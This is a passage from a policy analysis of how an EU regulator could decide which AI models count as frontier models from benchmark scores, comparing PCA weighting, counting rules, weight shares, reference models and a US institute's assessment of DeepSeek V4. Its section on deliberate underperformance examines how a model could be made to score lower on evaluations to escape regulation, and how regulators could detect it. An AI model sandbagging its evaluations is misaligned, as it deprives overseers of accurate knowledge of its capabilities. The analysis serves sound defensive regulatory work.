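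Bad data for one model changes the coefficients, which affects the results for every other model. The four lowest HumanEval scores, including DeepSeek-R1's 22.6%, account for about three quarters of the variance on that benchmark. Without them, the standard deviation would fall from 23 points to 10, and each point on HumanEval would probably count for much more. A regulator would need to clean the data before fitting the coefficients.

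The first component explains 69% of the variance in this table, and the next two explain 18% and 6%. So nearly a third of the differences between models, some real and some due to errors, do not affect the result. Zhu's first component explained 79% on a cleaner table with 12 benchmarks.

### What the robustness tests measure

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changes when the data change. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when as many pairs swap as stay.

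| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swap, out of 528 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one benchmark | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Remove two benchmarks | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |
| Add random noise of 2.5 points to every score | 0.97 | 9 |
| Add random noise of 5 points to every score | 0.91 | 23 |

Removing models matters even less. Tau averaged 0.98 when the authors dropped 20 of the 33 models at random, and 0.81 when they dropped 30. They conclude that the approach is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but in the annex with the results they call the tests preliminary and ask for a more rigorous analysis.

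These results are good if the aim is to rank models roughly, but they are little evidence about the verdicts. Most of the 528 pairs consist of models with clearly different abilities, such as o3-mini and Llama 2, and those pairs keep tau high even when other pairs change order. With the cut-off at GPT-4o, the verdicts depend only on the 32 pairs that include GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4o dropped 23 places and all the other models kept their order. Tau would be 0.91, the same as in the test without MMLU-Pro, but the number of frontier models would rise from 9 to 32. That is an extreme case, but tau would also be 0.91 if 23 pairs of weak models swapped order, which would change no verdicts.

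The models around the cut-off have similar scores, with Qwen2.5 72B at 1.11, GPT-4o at 0.99 and Mistral Large at 0.94. Four more right answers on the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would have put Mistral Large above GPT-4o. Under the paper's mildest noise, the test that gave a tau of 0.97, and with the coefficients held fixed, Mistral Large overtakes GPT-4o about 39% of the time and Qwen2.5 72B falls below GPT-4o about 26% of the time.

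Hobbhahn and colleagues consider even that much noise large. But the sampling error of a single run on GPQA-diamond is about 3.5 points for a model near the cut-off. Some of this error cancels out when comparing two models that answer the same questions, and averaging three runs, as they recommend, removes some more. A test of the method as a classifier would report how often each verdict changes, especially for the five or six models nearest the cut-off.

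### Other limits the authors acknowledge

Hobbhahn and colleagues say that nobody has fully shown what the first component means, and that doing so would take a more thorough study of what happens when parts of the data are removed. The method is also only as general as its benchmarks. A set of mathematics tests would miss most capabilities, and coding tests would be no use for assessing biology. Models and benchmarks change so quickly that the factors found today may not last, so Hobbhahn and colleagues want any policy that uses their method to allow for replacing it.

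### Deliberate underperformance

With a published formula, a provider can calculate exactly how far its model is above the cut-off and which benchmark would lower its combined score fastest. In the example, that benchmark is GPQA-diamond, where each point changes the combined score by 0.033. Qwen2.5 72B could have dropped below GPT-4o by getting about seven more of the 198 questions wrong. Even o3-mini, the top model, would fall to 0.94 if it scored zero on GPQA-diamond and kept its other scores. The screen is easier to exploit, since o3-mini would only have to lose 15 points on MMLU-Pro.

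Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish making a model worse from underelicitation, which means testing a good model badly. They would address the first by banning training on the test questions, whether to raise scores or lower them, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch violations. The regulator could also keep a hidden set of questions and treat a model as suspicious if it did much better on those than on the public ones.

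The proposed method would prescribe test conditions to guard against bad testing. On all four benchmarks, the model reasons step by step, sees no worked examples, and answers with a fixed setting for randomness. MMLU-Pro requires one run, and the other benchmarks require three each. If the regulator gets substantially better results using the provider's stated method, the regulator's results count.

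They also expect reputation to deter both tactics, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a weak model. But a provider could publish one score under the official conditions and advertise a higher one from its own set-up. The authors note that the best MMLU-Pro results come from elaborate prompting, with dozens of worked examples and several attempts, so customers would have no reason to find a gap between the two scores strange.

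Their claim that underelicitation is unlikely on question-and-answer tests also seems too optimistic. The conditions they list don't include a token limit, which is what ruined DeepSeek-R1's results. A provider could produce the same failure on purpose and call it an oversight. They suggest that the regulator supply ready-made test software, which could set the token limit. They concede that underelicitation is easier on agent tests, because results depend heavily on the tools and instructions given to the model.

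The regulator's power to rerun the tests is the strongest of these safeguards. It works best if the regulator reruns them for every model near the cut-off, including models whose providers report scores below it.

### A scale built from cognitive domains

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another study in the collection, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) address an earlier legal question, whether a model is general-purpose at all. They measure four cognitive domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They chose these from a list of 14 abilities that draws on research into human intelligence, and accept that other choices would be defensible.

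The proposed method uses ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) instead of averaging benchmark accuracy, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. This objection to averaging also applies to the simplified version by Hobbhahn and colleagues. In ADeLe, a language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a task requires. More than 16,000 tasks have such ratings. A model's ability in a domain is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When measuring reasoning at level 3, for example, the method leaves out tasks that demand more than level 3 of any other ability, so that a model doesn't fail for an unrelated reason.

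The advantage of the ADeLe scale for a regulator is that it does not change when the benchmarks do, whereas under the PCA method a new benchmark or a new table of models changes the coefficients and the zero point. But Burden and colleagues would like to tie the scale to human performance, which is hard to do at the top. If level 5 means a task that one person in 100,000 can solve, checking it directly would take a sample of around that size, so they would have to extrapolate or recruit experts.

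For the 15 language models tested, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the domain scores usually differed by less than 0.1, because each model's abilities were fairly even. The cut-off mattered much more. Under all three means, eight models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one, OpenAI's o1, at 4.5. GPT-5's geometric mean was near zero in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* because that study included domains in which the model had almost no ability.

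Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as a level that captures the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, though they do not prescribe a cut-off. Their table has GPT-4o at 3.90, so it would narrowly miss a cut-off of 4.0. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers would pass with 4.13, which is further evidence that R1's 31st place in the PCA table is the result of a faulty test.

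The 2025 proposal also tests counting the domains in which a model reaches the cut-off. Requiring all of them would exclude a model that falls short in just one, so the proposal suggests three out of four as a possible rule. For models near the cut-off, changing the required number by one often reversed the result.

### Adding safety benchmarks

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025), who also co-wrote the PCA study, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that measures both general capability and risk, because a high level of one is different from a high level of the other. One trigger is a capability score of the kind described above. The other is evidence from safety benchmarks that a model tends to cause harm or is easy to misuse, for example in cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons.

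All general-purpose models would first undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of human control. Models that score below a minimum capability level and show no warning signs would normally be exempt from further testing. All other models, and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would undergo more demanding safety tests.

The study is less clear about the final decision, which would rest on "a combination" of the two kinds of evidence. If either trigger is enough, the class would include models that are not at the frontier. If a model must set off both, a highly capable model with good safety results could stay out of the class, which conflicts with the Commission's view that safeguards do not remove a model from it. The first reading fits Vanschoren's argument better, because much of it concerns dangerous models that are not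 at the frontier. Such models would probably need a Commission decision under Article 51(1)(b) to enter the class.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for a decision of this kind. ESM3 designs proteins and was trained with less compute than the Act's threshold. The paper bases its case on the help the model could give at certain stages of developing a biological threat. Exam, mathematics and coding benchmarks would be of no use for assessing this risk. Whether ESM3 is general enough to fall under these rules is a separate dispute, and the four cognitive domains would not obviously suit it either.

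Safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity fairly advanced and those for manipulation and loss of control early-stage. Safety benchmarks also need an aggregation rule. Emmerson and colleagues sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code of Practice's four main risks, first linking each test to a specific harm because the legal categories are so broad. They found that the models' ranking also depended on the rule for combining results.

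### Developments since publication

The public debate about which models should be in the class has mostly been about compute. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on updating the compute threshold that September, and that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. The following spring, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the existing threshold within months.

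In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. They have the kind of expertise that Hobbhahn and colleagues called for. According to *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), the panel's remit includes model classification and evaluation methods. The panel could review a list of benchmarks or advise on a reference model, but the announcement mentions neither.

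The AI Office and the JRC also co-wrote an article in *Science* on how to learn about a model's risks without overburdening its provider (Knowledge4Policy, *New paper in Science*, 2026). The article is about the duties of providers whose models are already in the class.

In November 2026, three months after enforcement began, Martino Lena wrote in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the meaning of "frontier" still depended partly on providers' own criteria. Lena proposed that providers disclose such choices under a public taxonomy but remain free to make them. A common formula would go further by removing that choice, though providers that ran their own tests would keep some control over the scores used.

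## One table of scores judged by several rules

Hobbhahn and colleagues printed all the scores behind their worked example, so we can apply other rules to the same models and compare the verdicts. The calculations below do not come from their study. The scores are old and some are wrong, so the results are useful for comparing rules but not for ranking today's models.

GPT-4o is the reference model unless stated otherwise. The counts exclude the reference model because it always matches itself. The table shows every model that reaches GPT-4o's score on at least one benchmark, plus Llama 3.1 405B. Scores and averages are percentages.

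| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Average | PCA score | Benchmarks matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 84.4 | 3.11 | 4 |
| o1-preview | 81.3 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 95.1 | 80.3 | 2.79 | 4 |
| o1-mini | 73.9 | 59.6 | 88.0 | 93.9 | 78.9 | 2.53 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 86.0 | 73.7 | 2.10 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 71.5 | 1.83 | 3 |
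| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5 | 56.1 | 56.6 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 1.78 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.4 | 53.5 | 61.4 | 82.3 | 66.4 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 64.7 | 1.11 | 2 |
| **GPT-4o (reference)** | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 63.8 | 0.99 | – |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 63.5 | 0.94 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2 | 44.4 | 52.1 | 87.8 | 61.9 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Nova Pro | 68.8 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 0.74 | 2 |
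| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.4 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 81.1 | 58.2 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 46.7 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 63.4 | 46.8 | −0.51 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.8 | 29.8 | 47.7 | 57.9 | 44.3 | −0.93 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.3 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 15.2 | 34.0 | −1.75 | 1 |

The other 16 models fall short of GPT-4o on all four benchmarks, so they fail under every rule in the next table.

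| Rule | Models that match GPT-4o | Companies at the frontier, including OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match on all four benchmarks | 4 | 2 |
| Match on at least three | 6 | 4 |
| Mean rank among the 33 models | 6 | 4 |
| Mean log-odds | 7 | 4 |
| Plain average | 8 | 5 |
| PCA score | 8 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 9 | 6 |
| Match on at least two | 10 | 6 |
| Lowest score alone | 10 | 6 |
| Match on at least one | 15 | 8 |

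The same eight models pass under the plain average and the PCA score, and the top 15 rank in the same order. That supports Hobbhahn and colleagues' view that a simpler version would lose little. Applied to raw scores, their coefficients amount to rounded weights of 26% for MMLU-Pro, 32% for GPQA-diamond, 23% for MATH-level-5 and 20% for HumanEval, which are not far from equal.

Only o3-mini and o1-preview are undominated. o3-mini beats each of the other 31 models on all four benchmarks, but o1-preview beats it on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond. A regulator who defined the frontier as the undominated models would therefore include only one company and exclude GPT-4o itself.

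### Odd verdicts from counting

GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro pass if two matches are enough. Mistral Large fails, although it has a higher average than either.

Mistral Large beats GPT-4o by 8 points on MATH-level-5 and is between 2 and 4 points behind on every other benchmark. GPT-4o mini is 10.3 points behind on MMLU-Pro but leads by 4.5 points on MATH-level-5 and by 0.5 on GPQA-diamond, a difference of one question out of 198. Nova Pro leads by 1.6 points on MATH-level-5, ties on GPQA-diamond and is 8.5 points behind on HumanEval. The rule counts the tie as a full match and ignores the 8.5-point gap. If a match required a strictly higher score, Nova Pro would fail too.

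If only one match is required, Llama 3 8B passes because it is 0.1 points ahead on MATH-level-5. Llama 3.1 405B fails despite averaging 15 points more, missing on MMLU-Pro by 0.3 points. Llama 2 7B passes because of its implausible 73.3% in mathematics. A single wrong score can decide the result under a one-match rule if it is too high, or under an all-four rule if it is too low.

A tolerance margin still leaves odd results. If a model may score up to 5 points below GPT-4o on each benchmark, the number of models that match it on all four rises from four to seven, with the addition of Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. Mistral Large qualifies even though it fails the two-of-four count without the margin. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B have higher averages than Mistral Large but don't qualify, because both are 7.9 points behind GPT-4o on HumanEval.

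The same ten models pass on lowest score alone as pass with two matches. GPT-4o's lowest score is 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, where most of the models near it also score lowest. In practice, the lowest-score rule is close to a test of GPQA-diamond alone.

### Different averages, different borderline models

Mistral Large fails on the plain average by 0.35 points but passes on the geometric mean, by 61.2 to 61.0. The geometric mean depends on proportional differences between scores. Mistral Large scores eight points above GPT-4o's 47.6% in mathematics, a gain of 17%, which outweighs its losses of 4% to 5% on each of the other benchmarks.

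Averaging log-odds removes Qwen2.5 72B instead. GPT-4o gets about 9.2 HumanEval problems right for each one it gets wrong, and Qwen2.5 72B gets 4.6. On this scale, that difference cancels Qwen2.5 72B's 12.7-point lead in mathematics, where both models are near the middle of the range. Gemini 1.5 Flash passes narrowly, with a mean of 0.728 against GPT-4o's 0.725.

Both Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B fail on mean rank. Qwen2.5 72B ranks nine places below GPT-4o on HumanEval because so many models score between 82% and 90%, and its mean rank is 10.0 to GPT-4o's 9.6. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Nova Lite don't match GPT-4o on any benchmark, but both score slightly above Qwen2.5 72B on HumanEval. Removing them from the table improves Qwen2.5 72B's mean rank to 9.5 and leaves GPT-4o's at 9.6, so Qwen2.5 72B passes. Its result therefore depends on irrelevant models, the kind of dependence Arrow's theorem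 is about.

### How far the weights have to move

For a weighted average, only the differences from GPT-4o matter. Mistral Large's are −3.8 on MMLU-Pro, −2.0 on GPQA-diamond, +8.0 on MATH-level-5 and −3.6 on HumanEval. Let *w* be the weight of MATH-level-5, and let the other three benchmarks share the rest equally. Mistral Large passes if

8.0*w* − (3.8 + 2.0 + 3.6)(1 − *w*)/3 ≥ 0

The three deficits average 3.13, so this becomes 8.0*w* ≥ 3.13(1 − *w*), or 11.13*w* ≥ 3.13, which gives a break-even weight of 28.1%. With equal weights MATH-level-5 gets 25%, and it would be hard to explain to a provider why the weight should be 25% rather than 29%.

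Qwen2.5 72B passes with equal weights, but fails if MATH-level-5 counts for less than 19% or HumanEval for more than 33%, again with the other benchmarks sharing the rest equally. For other models, it takes a bigger change in weights to alter the result. Gemini 1.5 Flash fails once HumanEval counts for more than 44%. GPT-4o mini would pass only if MATH-level-5 counted for at least 47%, and Nova Pro only if it counted for at least 73%.

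### The share of weights under which a model passes

Changing one weight at a time covers only a few of the possible weightings. A regulator could instead consider all of them and report the share under which the candidate passes. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced a method of this kind for groups of decision makers who have not stated their preferences. The method finds which valuations would make each option the preferred one. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) describes a version for two options. This "pairwise winning index" is the probability that one option beats the other when the weights are drawn at random. Analysts often treat every set of weights as equally likely when they have no information about preferences.

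The share has an exact formula. *Betti numbers of random manifolds* (Farber and Kappeler, 2006) uses it in a study of hinged bars, but the geometry is the same. The possible weights form a simplex (a triangle for three benchmarks, a tetrahedron for four), and the line or plane where the two models tie cuts it in two. The share is a sum with one term for each benchmark on which the candidate leads. If *d*ᵢ is the candidate's lead on benchmark *i*, negative where it is behind, the term for benchmark *i* is the product of *d*ᵢ / (*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ) over all the other benchmarks *j*. This form requires all the leads to be different.

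Mistral Large leads on one benchmark only, so there is a single term:

(8.0 / 11.8) × (8.0 / 10.0) × (8.0 / 11.6) = 0.374

It passes with 37% of all weightings. The table also gives this percentage when every benchmark must get at least 10% or 20% of the weight.

| Model | Any weights | At least 10% each | At least 20% each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
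| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57% | 65% | 93% |
| Mistral Large | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 8B pass under fewer than 1% of weightings, and only when nearly all the weight is on one benchmark.

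The two extreme counting rules are the ends of this scale. A model that matches on all four benchmarks passes under every weighting, and a model that matches on at least one passes under some weighting, such as the one that counts only that benchmark. Between the ends, the share reflects the size of the leads and deficits, unlike counting. It ranks Mistral Large above GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o mini above Nova Pro, as the averages do. But it doesn't correct for bad data, so Llama 2 7B's mathematics score puts it above Nova Pro.

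Treating all weights as equally likely is a strong assumption. With four benchmarks, half of all weightings put more than half the weight on a single benchmark, which few experts would propose. A minimum weight of 20% per benchmark excludes these weightings, and only the results for Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Large then still depend on the weights. Experts could also narrow the range of weights by comparing models they know, as Arcidiacono and colleagues discuss. If everyone on a panel agreed that GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-4o mini, the regulator could discard the 22% of weightings that imply the opposite.

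Double counting affects the shares as well as the averages. If the table included a second mathematics benchmark on which every model scored exactly as it did on MATH-level-5, Mistral Large's share would rise from 37% to 69%, and the model would pass on the plain average too.

For longer lists of benchmarks, or more complicated limits on the weights, sampling is easier than using a formula. *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* (Calès, Chalkis and colleagues, 2018) covers the same calculation for investment portfolios, where the fractions held in each asset also sum to 1. One method it describes draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each asset, takes minus its logarithm, and divides each result by the sum of the results. (Dividing the random numbers themselves by their sum would produce too many nearly equal weights.) With 10,000 sets of weights, the standard error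 of a share is at most half a percentage point.

Calès worked at the Joint Research Centre, which also published the PCA proposal. The centre already varies weights when it checks other rankings. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) puts confidence intervals around the ranks of 139 economies to show how far the ranks depend on the method of calculation. The centre reports that the simulations covered missing data, weights and the aggregation formula, and that every published rank fell within its 90% interval. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies the share-of-weights approach to countries' AI rankings. The Commission could therefore publish such shares for AI models without developing a new technique.

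It would still have to choose a cut-off. Requiring a share above 50% gives the same eight models as the plain average. The share is more useful for showing how easily a verdict could be disputed. A provider whose model passes under 99.5% of weightings has little to gain from contesting the weighting, whereas one whose model passes under 57% has an obvious case for doing so.

### Removing a benchmark

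Removing a benchmark sets its weight to zero, and on the plain average this changes more verdicts than moderate reweighting does.

| Benchmark removed | Models that match GPT-4o | Change from the original eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini join |
| GPQA-diamond | 9 | Mistral Large joins |
| MATH-level-5 | 6 | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B leave |
| HumanEval | 9 | Mistral Large joins |

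Mistral Large fails when all four benchmarks are combined but passes on three of the four possible sets of three. GPT-4o, the reference model, is unusually weak in mathematics for its overall level, so any rule that gives mathematics more influence makes it easier for other models to match it. The regulator may never have intended this effect, which results from using one model, with its particular strengths and weaknesses, as the reference.

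### Changing the reference model

Four possible references from the same table give very different results. Each cell shows how many other models pass.

| Rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match on all four | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Match on at least three | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| PCA score or plain average | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Match on at least two | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
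| Match on at least one | 15 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

With o1-mini as the reference, only o3-mini and o1-preview pass on the PCA score, and all three are OpenAI models. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic references, but neither is in the table. A reference at that level would probably leave very few of these 33 models at the frontier. That might be right for 2025, since most of the 33 were no longer new.

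The reference could also be the best score recorded on each benchmark, which is one possible reading of Article 3(64). Here those scores are 81.3, 71.7, 95.2 and 97.0, which average 86.3. No model reaches that average, and o3-mini comes closest with 84.4, so the frontier would be empty.

### Which choices mattered most

Varying the number of required matches changed the most verdicts in this table, moving the count of models that match the frontier from 4 to 15. Changing the reference from GPT-4o to o1-preview cut the PCA count from 8 to 1. The count ranged from 6 to 10 when a benchmark was removed, from 6 to 9 when the kind of average changed, and from 7 to 9 when the weights varied with at least 20% on each benchmark. Replacing equal weights with PCA changed nothing. On this evidence, a regulator should work on the reference model first, even though the statistical method is the most technical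 part of the 2025 proposal.

The weights matter so little here partly because few models are close to GPT-4o. Six models average at least 7 points higher, and only five are within 3 points on either side. In a more crowded table, small changes in the weights would decide more cases. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had 4,576 models and six benchmarks. The model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Even with weights close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of draws. Each time the leader changed, at least one more model would have passed if the equal-weights leader had been the reference.

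Sha and Zhao also found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did, which agrees with the smaller table. When they removed MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place, even though another benchmark in the set ranked the models in almost the same order as MMLU-Pro.

The strongest models may also differ from one another more than the models just below them do. Sha and Zhao measure how many independent directions a set of scores has. The result is 1 if a single component explains all the variation and 6 if six benchmarks are unrelated. It was 2.68 for the strongest models on the leaderboard and 1.60 for the upper-middle group. Sha and Zhao suggest that companies at the top train for different things, some for reasoning and others for knowledge or following instructions. If so, weights would matter more in a table of current frontier models than in a table of models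 near GPT-4o's level.

Testing the same models again could also produce a different table. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compares 12 models under test configurations that differ in details such as the order of the answer options and how the software scores an answer. Eight of the 12 rank in the top three under at least one configuration. Mixtral 8x7B ranks 11th under the standard configuration and first under another, although its lead there is too small to mean much. In the 33-model table, DeepSeek-R1 fails every rule, but it would very probably have passed most of them with a higher token limit.

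## How a US government institute measures distance from the frontier

The US government also compares models with the frontier, but it reports the result as a time lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the model with open weights, which anyone can download.

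CAISI measured V4's distance from the frontier in time. It did not apply Article 3(64) or set a cut-off, so its figure doesn't determine whether V4 belongs in the systemic-risk class under EU law. But CAISI had to combine mixed benchmark scores into one result, as an EU regulator would, and DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks gave a very different answer.

### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI compared V4 with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The scores are percentages.

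| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
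| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| **All** | **Estimated ability** | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** | **749 ± 46** |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. V4's 32% score is an estimate from part of the set, which is a weakness because the table has no other cybersecurity score. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on them because of technical problems.

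CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-diamond, so a failure like the one that ruined DeepSeek-R1's scores in the 2025 proposal is much less likely. CAISI also controlled the agent software and token budgets to make the models' results comparable.

CAISI combined the scores with a one-parameter IRT model. It gave equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. Without these weights, benchmarks with more tasks would count for more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists 489 tasks for SWE-bench Verified and 30 for OTIS-AIME, so the first would count about 16 times as much as the second.

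Some tests still count more than others. Of the nine in the table, the hacking test and the abstract puzzles each get 20% of the weight, while each mathematics test gets 6.7%. The ability estimates also draw on data beyond the table, since CAISI fitted the IRT model to 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

When AI models have taken the same tests, a one-parameter statistical model ranks them in the same order as their weighted averages. Weighted averages alone would therefore put GPT-5.5 above Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 above V4. The statistical model is needed to fill gaps in the table and to place older AI models, which took different tests, on the same scale.

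### What the point gaps mean

CAISI's scale resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, and every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(gap / 400)

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4, so its odds are 3.1 times as high. On a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance, Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance and GPT-5.4 mini has a 43% chance.

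The table gives 95% confidence intervals. If the errors for different models are independent, the gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 is between 160 and 238 points, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

Under the one-parameter model, the factor of 14 is the same for every task, but the ratios calculated from benchmark scores are smaller and vary between benchmarks. If each model's score is treated as its chance of success, GPT-5.5's odds are 5.2 times V4's on the hacking test and 1.3 times V4's on FrontierScience. These ratios are below 14 partly because a benchmark includes some tasks that are easy for both models and some that are nearly impossible for both. The difference between the hacking and science ratios may also mean that V4 is relatively weak at hacking, which a single ability score doesn't show.

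### Two months or eight

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 roughly matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performs like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. Both sets of scores can be accurate because they come from different tests.

DeepSeek's technical report did not include the hacking test, PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14, 16 and 17 points. On the other six benchmarks in CAISI's table, V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 87.2%. Removing the three tests therefore puts V4 level with a two-month-old model.

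DeepSeek may have chosen tests on which its model did well, as companies often do. Test questions may also have ended up in the model's training data and raised its scores, a problem known as contamination. CAISI describes PortBench and its ARC-AGI-2 set as uncontaminated, and V4 does poorly on both. In software, V4 is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench.

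But GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern as V4, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Contamination also cannot easily explain why V4 trails in hacking, because that benchmark is public. The table is good evidence that the choice of tests mattered, but weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on test questions.

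An earlier evaluation gives some support to DeepSeek's side. When CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it published GPT-5's scores for comparison. Four of those benchmarks appear in the V4 table too, and V4 is ahead of GPT-5 on all of them:

| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 report | DeepSeek V4, May 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 74 |
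| GPQA-diamond | 86.9 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 97 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 96 |

Test conditions may have changed between the two reports, especially for SWE-bench Verified, where results depend on the agent software and the token budget. Still, if V4 is only as capable as GPT-5 overall, it must do worse than GPT-5 on some of the other tests, and the eight-month figure depends on those tests.

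CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". Committing in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping tests after seeing which model does better on them. A regulator could make such a commitment easy to check by publishing the list of benchmarks before testing begins.

Even a list fixed early reflects someone's judgment, here that hacking deserves a fifth of the weight and long documents none. CAISI also has an institutional interest in the comparison. NIST has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks assessing the systems of American companies and "adversaries" and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. This is no evidence that the scores are wrong, and others can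 check the results on most of the benchmarks because they are public. But outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, one of the three tests that matter most.

### Other rules applied to the same scores

The following calculations apply rules from earlier sections to CAISI's table, but CAISI did not do the calculations itself. GPT-5.4 mini is missing because it has no abstract-reasoning score.

| Rule | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
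| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average of nine benchmarks | 86.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Average with equal weight per domain | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 |
| The same, without abstract reasoning | 84.1 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
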